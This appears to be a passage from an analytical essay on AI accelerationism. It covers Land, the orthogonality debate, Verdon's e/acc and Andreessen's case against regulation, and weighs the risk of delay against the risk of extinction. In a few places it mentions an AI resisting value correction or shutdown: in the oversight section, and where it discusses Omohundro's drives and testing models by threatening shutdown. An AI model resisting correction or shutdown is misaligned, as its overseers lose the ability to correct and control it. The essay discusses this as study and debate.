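As a fallback, Land argues that some will choose to think without limits and others won't. He then asks which side will win, and the rest of his case depends on the answer.

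### Would the unrestricted mind win?

The most careful recent defence of Land's forecast is *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, by the pseudonymous lumpenspace (2026), on the forum LessWrong. Lumpenspace agrees that a genius paperclip maker is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring kindness, and denies only that real training, self-modification and competition would be likely to produce such a machine. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar distinction. It accuses AI safety advocates of defending the modest claim that any combination of intelligence and motivation is possible, while relying on the bolder claim that the two have almost nothing to do with each other.

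Lumpenspace's main argument is that keeping a foolish goal puts a machine at a disadvantage. "Paperclip" is a human-scale idea, so a machine whose understanding of physics had gone far beyond ours would have to keep working out which arrangements of matter still counted as paperclips. It would also have to keep serving the goal after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. It would be competing with rivals that had none of these burdens.

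*The Obliqueness Thesis* (Taylor, 2024) supplies some of the theory behind this. Jessica Taylor, a former Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher who had earlier reviewed *Xenosystems*, argues that people and machines frame their goals in terms of a picture of the world, which changes with intelligence. Human wants formed long before anyone knew any physics, and nobody has found a satisfactory way to carry old goals over into a new picture. Taylor therefore rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that making an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

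Taylor also rejects the opposite view, which Land calls the "diagonal", that goals converge as intelligence grows. The argument draws on the theory of rational choice. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. It will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with and less money. Intelligent agents will tend to get rid of preferences like these, so intelligence does affect what they want. But the theory requires only that preferences be consistent, and an agent can be as consistent in wanting paperclips as in wanting knowledge. Values would therefore shift as intelligence increased without all arriving at the same place. "Oblique" refers to an angle between the two extremes. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, which is very close to Land's position, but admits that it is unclear what the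 number measures.

One reader of the LessWrong essay objected that ants are very successful without being clever, and that small, fast-copying agents might likewise overwhelm a few brilliant ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the future, and that if they were, humans could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This answers the ant example but not the broader objection. Thinking uses energy, and selection favours more of it only when the benefit outweighs the energy used. If nothing new remained to discover, the winner might be an unintelligent machine that copied itself very efficiently.

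Unlike Land, lumpenspace says what would count against the theory. It would be less plausible if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets while their understanding of the world changed, or if agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat intelligence-seekers in complex environments. Researchers could test both on a small scale now, which makes lumpenspace's argument better than Land's even if it turns out to be wrong.

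### Does winning make it good?

Even if the intelligence-seekers would win, that alone doesn't show that anyone should be glad. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the mistake as "might made it is, therefore it was ought". He asks whether admirers of strength would still admire it if it ran prison camps, or if the strongest thing turned out to be a grey goo of self-copying machines. He adds that anyone who just wants to back the final winner should back empty space, since physics will outlast technology. Carlsmith thinks very few accelerationists would take the worship of strength that far, though he makes an exception for Land.

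Land's defenders can say that intelligence is valuable in itself, not just powerful. In one essay, Lumpenspace finds it far from obvious that only human brains can steer the universe towards understanding and beauty, and objects to the idea that a world without humans at its centre has no value. This is a serious position, but it is a judgment about what matters, and competition can't prove it. Lumpenspace also doesn't promise that the future will be nice to humans.

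Land calls ordinary human concerns "monkey business", and Pollack replies that he is "with the monkeys". He turns Land's naturalism against him, arguing that if nature contains no higher purposes, then intelligence has no natural rank above human happiness either, and people are free to prefer happiness.

### Could anyone stop the contest?

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which Carlsmith quotes at length, shares much of Land's diagnosis. Alexander uses Moloch, a god in the Bible to whom people sacrificed their children, as a name for competition that nobody controls. A factory that pays to keep a river clean loses customers to one that doesn't, until every factory pollutes. Whenever competitors can gain power by giving up something good, the ones that give it up tend to win. Land sides with this process, but Alexander wants to end it by installing "a Gardener over the entire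 universe" who would protect human values.

Bostrom calls such a power a singleton, meaning an authority without serious rivals. It is the best counterexample to Land, whose argument depends on competition, because a ruler without rivals can pursue goals that would put it at a disadvantage against competitors. Lumpenspace calls this the strongest objection and replies that even a sole ruler would have to repair itself, control its own descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't predict, all of which takes great intelligence. That is true, but it only gives the ruler a reason to use intelligence as a means, and lumpenspace concedes that a machine with a stupid goal might only have to win once.

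A gardener could also be a tyrant, and Alexander admits that with perfect central control "you risk Stalin". There may be milder remedies. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests that niceness can triumph if we assume people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. Ordinary law also works against Moloch, since a rule that binds every factory on the river removes the advantage of polluting. Such a rule has to cover all the serious competitors, but not the universe. For the most powerful AI, that would mean agreement among several countries.

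### What follows for oversight

If Land is entirely right, no developer can guarantee that a superintelligence will keep the values its makers gave it, so no developer could comply with a law requiring that guarantee. This is a poor reason to drop regulation, and people who want to ban superintelligence often make the same prediction. Anyone who wants humans to stay in charge would have more reason to cap the computation used in training, or to forbid AI systems from improving themselves, because no one could repair the result later. Land's view counts against such limits only if one adds that they are bound to fail or that humans have no good claim to control. Most existing rules would still make sense because they cover software that doesn't rewrite its own purposes, such as programs that read medical scans.

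If Land is half right in the way Taylor proposes, people can still influence what AI values, but they can't settle it permanently. Taylor compares the task to steering a boat in a current, where ignoring the current and merely drifting are both mistakes. In a comment under Taylor's essay, Wei Dai argued that alignment matters as much as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those values resemble ours.

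For regulators, this would mostly change when checks happen. A test before release shows how a model behaves at its current level of ability, so approval would have to be provisional, with new tests after every large gain in ability. Systems that retrain themselves would need the closest monitoring because their values could shift between inspections. Developers would also have to keep earlier versions and a way to restore them, since a changed model might resist attempts to change its values back.

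## Effective accelerationism and its argument against top-down rules

Guillaume Verdon agrees with Land that capitalism is a kind of intelligence, but he thinks it works in our favour and wants to help it along. His movement, e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), mainly opposes letting any central authority decide how AI develops.

### How the movement began

Verdon was working on secret projects at X, the research arm of Google's parent company, when he opened an anonymous Twitter account during the pandemic. He told the physicist Stephen Hsu in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* (July 2026) that he picked the name Beff Jezos so that people would think he worked at Amazon. He met another anonymous user, Bayeslord, in Twitter's live audio rooms, and in May 2022 he announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in a tweet that he later conceded was partly a joke. Garry Tan, the president of the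 startup investor Y Combinator, and Marc Andreessen both adopted the label. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, many other supporters didn't work on AI, and e/acc appealed to them as an answer to years of public worry about the tech industry.

*Forbes* unmasked Verdon in December 2023, apparently by matching his voice in recorded talks with his voice in the audio rooms. He then disclosed that he ran Extropic, a company that designs AI chips. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that powerful people now knew where to apply pressure to silence him (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, December 2023).

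Verdon has since described Jezos as a character he played. Twitter rewarded extreme opinions, and most people around him in the San Francisco Bay Area were worried about AI, so he took the opposite extreme to pull opinion back. His long interviews, in which he concedes several points, are therefore a better guide to his views than his tweets.

### The appeal to physics

The movement's main text is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon wrote as Jezos in July 2022. It argues in short points from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, to a conclusion about regulation. The argument uses two physical concepts. Free energy is energy that can do work, like the energy in petrol. Entropy measures how far energy has spread out into forms that can't do work, such as the waste heat from an engine.

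Verdon relies on the physicist Jeremy England, who studied matter that sits in surroundings at a steady temperature while an outside source keeps pushing energy through it, such as a pool of chemicals in sunlight. England's theory of "dissipative adaptation" holds that, other things being equal, such matter is more likely to end up in arrangements that absorb more of the energy and give it off as heat. Algae, for example, absorb sunlight, use it to make more algae, and release heat. Verdon infers that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. He treats evolution as one case of this tendency and intelligence as a faster one, since a clever animal can find new food within its own lifetime. He concludes that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe".

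The mathematics starts from a result that the physicist G. E. Crooks published in 1999. It compares the chance of a process with the chance of the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^S

Here S is the entropy that the process releases into its surroundings, in natural units. If S is 10, the forward process is about 22,000 times more likely than the reverse. Everyday events release far more entropy than that, which is why nobody sees billiard balls draw heat out of the cloth and roll back to where they started.

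England used this to compare two outcomes of the same process. In his equation, an outcome is more likely if it is close to thermal equilibrium, if it is easy to reach, if the system dissipates a lot of energy on the way, and if that amount varies little between paths. Verdon's argument uses only the dissipation term and assumes that the others don't outweigh it.

In *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critic on the forum LessWrong finds no mistake in England's derivation but doubts that it predicts much. The critic imagines a single tree inside a wall that lets only light and heat through. The tree turns sunlight into heat, but bare soil would too, so the tree hardly changes the total. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but much nearer the Sun, so it receives and dissipates about as much solar energy, yet nothing lives there. Whether life appears depends on chemistry, and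 the equation is no substitute for studying it. England's result also requires an outside source of energy. The Earth has one, but as far as anyone knows the universe as a whole does not, so his theory can't show that the universe has a goal.

Thermodynamics also does not determine how fast things happen. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature, yet diamonds last for billions of years because their atoms would have to get over an energy barrier to rearrange themselves. Even if physics did favour a civilisation full of intelligent machines, it would not favour reaching it in ten years over a thousand, so it provides no argument against spending six months on a safety test.

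The critic's most damaging point is that someone who took the second law as a guide to action, and so tried to maximise entropy, would throw the Earth into a black hole. Black holes hold far more entropy than all the stars, and throwing matter into a large one produces more entropy than life could ever produce from the same matter.

Verdon has since put less weight on entropy. In 2026 he told Hsu that what is good is persistence and the capture of free energy, and he measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. A civilisation that fell into a black hole would rank low on that scale, so the revised view avoids the objection. But England's equation gives this view much less support, because it favours dissipation whether or not anything survives to continue it. Verdon now also draws on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose "free energy" is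 a statistical measure related to surprise that living things keep low. Verdon says that the two quantities go together, and he plans to publish papers on this with people from Friston's circle.

### Does physics say what is good?

Even if the physical prediction were correct, it would not establish what people should aim for. A reader commenting on the founding text made this point with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer, telling her that the universe wills her death so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can return to the soil. In *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*, Adams and Hoffman (2024) raised a similar difficulty with Verdon, pointing out that cancer also grows. A large share of children also used to die of natural causes before they were five, and hardly anyone thinks medicine was wrong to interfere.

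Verdon replies that his measure, unlike its rivals, is objective. He describes effective altruists as trying to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering, which he thinks leads to slot machines and TikTok. He regards pleasure and pain as rough signals of whether an organism is likely to survive, so he would rather measure survival directly. He compares critics who find this inhuman to the people who were angry with Galileo for saying that the Earth was not the centre of the universe.

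The claim about signals is reasonable as biology, since pain probably evolved because it kept animals alive. But a person with a toothache minds the pain as well as what it indicates, and would still mind it if a dentist proved that the tooth was harmless. Energy use is easier to measure than happiness, which is a reason to trust the measurement but doesn't show that energy use matters. No observation like Galileo's evidence about the Earth's position could show that a civilisation using twice as much energy is better.

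If the "will of the universe" is as strong a tendency as Verdon suggests, a movement to advance it is unnecessary. But if people can resist it, they need some reason other than physics to decide whether they should.

### Markets, variety and Fisher's theorem

The economic part of the founding text doesn't depend on the physics and is much stronger. Verdon calls states, companies and other groups "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. In a market, the resources tend to go to the groups that are useful to others. Capitalism therefore works as a form of intelligence that keeps searching for value and shifting people and money towards it. In a footnote, he credits Land with stressing the same idea.

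Verdon then argues that this search works better when the things competing are more varied. He appeals to a theorem of the British statistician Ronald Fisher, which says that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fitness here means the number of copies that each member leaves in the next generation, and variance measures how far members differ from the average. The simplest example has two groups of 100 members that reproduce at different rates:

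| | Fitness 1.0 and 1.2 | Fitness 0.6 and 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness at the start | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Members one generation later | 100 and 120 | 60 and 160 |
| Average fitness one generation later | about 1.109 | about 1.327 |
| Gain (variance divided by average) | about 0.009 | about 0.23 |

Both populations start with the same average, but the more varied one improves 25 times as fast. Its gain then drops to about 0.15 in the next generation and 0.07 in the one after, because the stronger group crowds out the weaker and leaves less variety to select from. A population needs a constant supply of new variants to keep improving. In Verdon's view, regulators do harm by cutting off that supply. A rule that makes every company build AI in the same approved way may prevent some bad products, but it also ends the experiments that would have led to the next improvement.

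The theorem leaves out what happens to individual members. In the example, none of them got any fitter, and the average rose because 40 of the 100 members in the weakest group disappeared. That is tolerable when the members are restaurants, since a cook whose employer closes can work somewhere else, but it is harder to accept when they are people or countries. Verdon accepts this. He told Hsu that governments adapt poorly because they rarely die out as companies do, but that selection among countries would be devastating for the people who live in them.

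Even among products, fitness doesn't guarantee welfare. A product spreads if people keep buying it, and an addictive one can spread very well. Verdon blames the pursuit of pleasure for slot machines and TikTok, but the market he admires selected both.

The more serious limit is that the losses of Fisher's weak group don't hurt the strong group, so the population can survive any number of bad experiments. Suppose instead that each round of experiment carries a 1% chance of destroying everyone. The chance of surviving 100 rounds is then about 37% (0.99^100). The average fitness of the surviving populations might be very high, but nearly two thirds of the populations would be gone. If a rule cut the risk to 0.1% per round, the chance of survival would rise to about 90%, which could be worth slower progress.

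Hsu, who mostly sympathises with Verdon, put a version of this to him. He said people who worry about AI would accept as much variance as they could get, as long as the risk of a disaster for humans was kept as low as possible. Verdon replied that nobody can have both, because great innovations are also extreme and unpredictable events. He argued that a society that suppresses extremes loses those innovations too, and then becomes too rigid to cope when the world changes. He compares this to keeping money out of the market, where it is safe but doesn't grow.

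This is true of crude rules. A government that forbade every unpredictable use of AI would prevent some wonderful ones. But rules can limit the worst outcomes without limiting the best ones equally. Laboratories that study dangerous viruses work behind sealed doors, and this has not stopped biologists from trying new things elsewhere. The investing comparison also works against Verdon, since sensible investors take many risks but avoid any single bet that could cost them everything, because they want to keep investing.

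So the argument depends on whether AI experiments can cause disasters that nobody recovers from. Verdon refuses to put a probability on this. He told Fridman that society is a chaotic system, in which small uncertainties about the present grow into huge ones about the future, and that evolution has biased people towards imagining frightening outcomes. When he asks worried people to describe the chain of events leading to extinction, he usually finds a step that he considers physically impossible or very unlikely.

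It is fair to ask what chain of events would lead to disaster. But if chaos makes a forecast of disaster worthless, it also makes Verdon's forecast that the future will be "better and grander" worthless. He also estimates risks himself in the same interview, judging tyranny through concentrated AI much more likely than a *Terminator*-style disaster. If nobody can tell whether the risk in each round is 1% or zero, that does not justify proceeding as though it were zero.

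Verdon also replies that worrying makes things worse. He uses the word "hyperstition", which came out of Land's circle at Warwick, for a belief that helps to make itself true. People obsessed with engineered viruses, he argues, start to explore how to make them, and then one escapes. This can happen, and he also thinks that writers who warned about superhuman AI inspired the founders of the companies now building it. Yet he told Hsu that an accelerated civilisation could protect itself from asteroids, while a stagnant one might persuade itself that they weren't a problem, and in that case thinking about the danger saves people.

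### What regulators can't know

Verdon makes several arguments against regulators without separating them. He argues that officials see little of what happens because information gets lost or distorted as it passes up a hierarchy. Their models are also too simple, accounting only for a rule's direct effect and perhaps one reaction to it. Even with perfect surveillance, they would have to describe the economy in terms humans can understand, and he thinks it is too complex for that. He also argues that a system that depends on a few people at the top fails if somebody bribes or replaces them. Verdon would let the market determine what a new technology is good for, because he thinks "over-regulating" suppresses variety and slows progress.

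Most of this argument does not depend on thermodynamics, and the economist Friedrich Hayek made a very similar one without it in 1945. He observed that the knowledge an economy uses is scattered among millions of people and that much of it never reaches a central office. If tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, and manufacturers around the world use less of it without needing to know why. A planner who tried to get the same result by issuing instructions would need to know what each factory could use instead. Someone who tried in 2022 to list the permitted uses of chatbots would have faced the same difficulty.

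Verdon drew a more precise conclusion from this in 2026, when he told Hsu that he used to want no central control but now thinks some balance is right. Because so few "bits of information" reach the top, he said, few bits of control should come back down. His model is the United States Federal Reserve, which he described as setting only the interest rate and leaving the rest to companies. He added that it is best to have no AI regulation until people understand how the technology works, and that no current proposal has the right scope.

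This test is useful, but it counts against some rules much more than others. To issue a detailed licence for each use of AI, officials would need to know what only users know. They need almost no such knowledge to require accident reports, which would give them more information and so help with the problem Verdon describes. Not every rule creates a weak point at the top, either, since companies could go on working normally if a reporting office were corrupt or inactive.

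Hayek's argument also has a known gap, because prices leave out costs that fall on people outside the sale. If a company's model helps a fraudster empty a pensioner's bank account, the loss isn't reflected in the model's price, so the price gives neither the company nor its customer a reason to reduce it. An official can notice this without understanding the whole economy. That takes knowledge of a particular harm, and a specialist agency may well have more of that knowledge than buyers do.

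### What Verdon wants from governments

Verdon proposes liability instead of regulation, which would put some of those costs into the price. He told Fridman that anyone who deploys an AI system should answer for what it does. He argues that companies would then refuse to buy unreliable AI, and that the market would make AI reliable sooner than "heavy-handed regulations" written with the help of the leading firms would. He and Bayeslord have both said that they support work on making AI reliable.

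Fridman read Verdon four recommendations from a group of researchers that included the neural network pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The group wanted independent auditors inside AI laboratories, a third of research budgets spent on safety, compulsory safety measures when a model turns out to have dangerous abilities, and liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon called the budget share arbitrary and said that private auditors would appear on their own, because customers would want proof of reliability. He didn't address the compulsory safety measures.

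He trusts customers too much. Buyers want a product that works for them, and a criminal who buys an AI system to write fraudulent emails may be satisfied with it. Private auditors also tend to depend on the companies they judge. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage investments while the sellers were paying them. Liability is a better answer, but a company can pay damages only up to what it is worth, which would not cover a catastrophe.

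Verdon's strongest demand is that nobody should hold too much of the power AI brings. He fears that a few companies and the state will jointly control the best systems, and he told Fridman that he wanted a "separation of AI and state". His experience with quantum computers shaped this view. Because these machines are so easily disturbed, engineers spread each piece of information over many parts so that no single fault can destroy it. In November 2023, a few OpenAI board members nearly brought the company down by dismissing its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Verdon took this as proof that AI lacked this kind of protection.

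He therefore wants strong models that anyone can download, so that free models stay close behind the best commercial ones. He also wants computing power spread widely. In 2023 he named the chip designer Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines TSMC needs, as points where one attack or monopoly could capture the whole field. Extropic is his attempt to provide another source of computing power. Verdon would profit if he were right, and he acknowledges the bias.

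His best-known proposal is a "Second Amendment for AI", named after the clause of the United States Constitution that protects the right to bear arms. It was already the headline topic of Reason's December 2024 interview, *Guillaume Verdon*. In 2026 he told Hsu that he wants two constitutional protections. One would extend free speech to what AI systems write, so that no central body decides what people may read and think. The other would protect the right to own computing power, because, he argued, a government that banned advanced chips for everyone but itself could rule as it liked. He wants each person to own an AI that learns from them and answers only to them, though he doesn't expect a supercomputer in every basement.

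It is odd for a movement against top-down rules to ask for two of the strongest rules a country can make. Still, these rules would bind only the state, which is consistent with distrust of officials but leaves companies unrestrained. A right to own chips doesn't help people who can't afford them, and it would protect a company with a million chips at least as well as a student with one. If a single firm pulled far ahead, keeping AI power spread out might take antitrust law or a duty to share, which only governments can impose. Verdon answers that rivals have always caught up so far, and in 2023 he pointed to Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral. That is evidence about the past few years, but Fridman was worried about what would happen if rivals stopped catching up.

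Making powerful AI widely available also gives it to people who want to do harm. Verdon replies that the remedy for an attacker with a good AI is a defender with a better one. This works only if defence can keep up with attack, which varies by field. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) features a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin on how far anyone can steer AI acceleration.

Cheap and widely available computing would also make AI harder to monitor, a consequence Verdon mentions less often. He warns that limits on AI would require a world government to watch "every ounce of compute" and every person in a basement. That isn't true at present for the most capable models, because training them takes huge numbers of chips from the few suppliers he himself lists. Governments could monitor those chips without searching anyone's home. If Extropic or a competitor made computing as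 cheap and plentiful as he hopes, governments could no longer do this, and his warning would become accurate, partly through his own efforts.

Verdon does accept one rule that many regulators also want. When Fridman asked about armies of bots, Verdon said that people should be able to prove they are human without giving their names, and that bots should be clearly identifiable. He hoped the platforms would arrange this themselves.

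### Whether it matters if humans survive

The founding text offers little reassurance to people who want humans to remain in charge. Jezos writes that e/acc has no special loyalty to the "biological substrate", the flesh and blood that minds currently run on. He describes himself as a post-humanist and expects that consciousness will have to move into machines to spread to the stars. He thinks that wanting to keep the human form forever will one day seem as mistaken as believing that the Sun goes round the Earth.

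In interviews, Verdon mostly predicts that humans and machines will merge, and he doesn't say that machines should kill anyone. He told Fridman that people already extend themselves with phones, and that humans working with AI make a very powerful combination. Fridman raised an argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who agrees that AI is undergoing a kind of evolution but thinks this evolution will favour AIs over humans. Verdon answered that the selection happens through the market, where people run the AI systems that are useful to them and drop the rest, much as their ancestors turned wolves into dogs.

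Dogs turned out well for humans because humans controlled their breeding. The comparison with AI holds as long as people decide which AI systems run, and weakens as companies hand more of those decisions to AI. It also fits badly with Verdon's belief that the world will end up with whichever arrangement grows fastest. If humans slow growth, he has to choose between growth and humans, and nothing in physics suggests he would choose humans.

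By 2026 he was more open about this. He told Hsu that he expects some humans to stay as they are and slowly die out, others to change their own genes, perhaps with AI's guidance, and others to merge with machines. He also expects machines with no tie to humans at all, and says he is at peace with all of these futures. He wants a morality that doesn't depend on what a mind is made of, and asks how humans and machines might be brought to care about each other's survival.

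This concern is defensible, because if a machine can suffer, it matters how people treat it, whatever it is made of. But Verdon's optimism about the long run depends on the machines being conscious. His only argument for that is a claim in the founding text, made without evidence, that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out in evolution. If he is wrong, accelerating could fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing and end the consciousness he wants to spread.

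Verdon told Hsu that he is "Landian" in believing that capitalism is literally equivalent to an AI algorithm. But Land thinks that politics can't command the process and denies that acceleration is progress, while Verdon thinks that growth is good, that individuals can steer far more than they suppose, and that belief in a better future helps to bring it about. He told Hsu that he had set out to shift opinion so that governments wouldn't over-regulate AI, that his side had won for now, and that things would have gone badly if nobody had tried. Verdon campaigns because he believes that regulation could work well enough to stop what he wants, whereas Land, who expects regulation to fail anyway, would have no reason to.

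## Marc Andreessen's case: delay costs lives and rules protect incumbents

Verdon set out to change opinion about AI, and Marc Andreessen turned a similar outlook into a case that legislators could act on. In two 2023 essays on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, he argued that slowing AI down kills people whom AI would have saved. He also argued that AI rules end up protecting the largest AI companies from competition, whatever the rules' advocates intend. Neither claim depends on thermodynamics or Land's theory of capital.

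### Five fears about AI

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen starts by observing that more intelligent people tend to do better at almost everything, from staying healthy to settling conflicts. He argues that AI will add to everyone's intelligence, so every child will have a patient tutor and every scientist a tireless assistant. He then considers five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, make inequality much worse, or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last. In response, he proposes enforcing existing laws, since hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, and giving defenders AI too.

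Andreessen dismisses the fear of extinction because, he argues, AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. The toaster comparison misses the worriers' argument, because Omohundro's drives, such as avoiding being switched off, require a machine to plan, not to be alive. Andreessen also asks, reasonably, what evidence could prove the worriers wrong. Researchers can test the fear by threatening AI systems with a shutdown and seeing what they do. The humanities professor Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, points out that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when he describes its benefits but treats it as mere code when he describes its dangers.

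### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen explains the demand for AI rules by comparing it to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists and other devout Christians supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining the country, while bootleggers got rich selling alcohol illegally. The economist Bruce Yandle popularized the pairing in the 1980s to explain why some rules survive. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe AI could destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to shield them from start-ups and free models. He repeated the comparison on a podcast sponsored by his own firm, Fortune (2023) reported.

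The argument is that fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. If every AI developer has to pay $1 million for a safety audit, a company with $2 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $2 million spends half. The large company may therefore support the audit because it gets rid of a competitor. Its lawyers can also help officials write the details. This is regulatory capture, and Andreessen thinks it happens even when the Baptists are right about the danger.

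Andreessen's evidence for regulatory capture is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger. But they had been growing for decades before the Act, and some of their largest takeovers happened during the crisis. The Act also made the biggest banks meet stricter standards than small ones. To show capture, Andreessen would need evidence that the banks grew because of the law.

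Late in 2024 Andreessen offered more direct evidence, saying Biden administration officials had told him that AI would be a matter of two or three big companies working closely with the government, and that he shouldn't fund AI start-ups. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) revived this account after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower AI development and more regulation. If the officials did say this, they wanted something close to the cartel Andreessen had predicted. But he was paraphrasing private meetings, and the officials may only have been predicting that few companies could afford to build frontier models.

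Amodei's appeal shows how hard it is to sort Baptists from bootleggers by what they say. The head of a leading company would ask for rules whether he wanted to shut out rivals or was frightened. The content of the rules is better evidence. A duty that applies only to models trained with a very large amount of computation falls on the leading companies and spares nearly everyone else, so it does little to keep out start-ups, at least until they train models that large. Andreessen's argument is a good reason to write rules this way, but not a reason to have none, because companies that profit from the absence of rules can also find sincere allies, such as libertarians who distrust every regulator.

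### What the state should still do

Andreessen wants the government to take an active role in AI. His 2023 essay ends with a plan in which big companies and start-ups build as fast as they can, the government neither obstructs nor subsidizes start-ups, and open-source AI faces no regulatory barriers. Governments would work with companies to use AI against crime, terrorism, disease and climate change. They would also work with industry and scientists to make American and Western AI dominant everywhere, including inside China. He calls a Chinese victory the greatest risk of all.

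This requires a lot from a state he considers too ignorant to plan an economy. He could answer that buying defences and funding science take less knowledge than managing a market. That distinction is reasonable, but it also allows some kinds of regulation, since an agency that knows enough to defend the country against AI-assisted bioweapons knows enough to ask developers whether their models help people make such weapons.

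His career also depended on the state more than his essays suggest. Morrow and Mascorro, in *The Most Powerful Tech Billionaire You've Never Heard Of*, argue that public money built his fortune and antitrust law protected his company. Andreessen co-wrote the Mosaic browser at a publicly funded computing centre. Although he writes in his manifesto that markets prevent monopolies, Netscape, the company he then co-founded, was central to the government's antitrust case against Microsoft.

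### The enemies

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed in October 2023 and is mostly a list of beliefs: that growth is the source of everything good, that technology is the only lasting source of growth, and that people should push intelligence and energy as high as they will go. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep about 2% of the value of their inventions and everyone else gets the rest. On this view, the public bears most of the loss when technology slows down.

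In the section headed "The Enemy", Andreessen says the enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people. He lists sustainability, social responsibility, tech ethics, risk management, existential risk, the precautionary principle, central planning, monopolies and regulatory capture. These have little in common. Banks and airlines, for example, practise risk management to stay in business.

Of the ideas Andreessen attacks, the precautionary principle matters most for AI. Under the version governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Andreessen attacks a stricter version, which forbids anything new until it is proven safe. He says it would have prevented nearly all progress since fire. He also says the principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, but historians usually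 trace it to 1970s West German environmental policy, especially on air pollution.

Nuclear power is still Andreessen's best example. Coal kills hundreds of times more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mostly through polluted air, so people died because cautious countries rejected reactors and burned coal instead. But no reactor accident could end civilisation, and the case for caution about AI concerns a mistake that nobody could correct afterwards. Andreessen himself uses precautionary reasoning about China, since he wants drastic action now to prevent a disaster that may never happen.

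### What a year of delay costs

In the manifesto Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls the resulting deaths "a form of murder". He mentions car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, but gives no figures.

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay means 6 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people. Six million is about 0.07% of 8.2 billion, so a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points.

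| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Cut in extinction risk that outweighs them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 million | 0.007 percentage points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.37 percentage points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.73 percentage points |

The lives lost to delay matter, and people who call for a pause should say why it is still justified. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of computer scientists in which 38% put the chance of a catastrophe such as extinction at 10% or more. For someone who holds that view and expects AI to prevent a tenth of deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes even a hundredth of the risk. Someone who expects the same benefit but puts the risk at 0.1% would need the delay to remove almost three quarters of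 it. The lives lost to delay therefore can't settle the matter without Andreessen's other claim, that the danger is imaginary.

The cut needed is even smaller if we count years of life instead of deaths, because most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each person it saved ten more years, while extinction took an average of forty years from everyone, the cut needed in the 10% row would fall from 0.07 to about 0.02 percentage points.

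### Counting people who don't exist yet

Extinction would also prevent every later birth. If about 130 million babies were born each year for another million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species, 130 trillion people would be born. Six million lives is about one part in 22 million of that number, so reducing the risk of extinction by one in 22 million would justify a year's delay.

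Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, took this reasoning much further. He estimated that every second of delay in settling our local group of galaxies loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years wastes a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction wastes all of it. By his estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

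Many people reject this way of counting. They think we owe nothing to people who will never exist, and they distrust any method that lets trillions of imaginary people outweigh millions of real deaths. Andreessen can't easily make this objection, because his manifesto calls the planet "dramatically underpopulated", wants at least 50 billion people, and hopes that our descendants will live among the stars. If those future people count, avoiding extinction matters far more than reaching that future a few years sooner.

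### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people should give much more weight to speed. He developed this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die without it.

He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise that to about 1,400. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases the average when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40. This is true for any *x* below about 97%.

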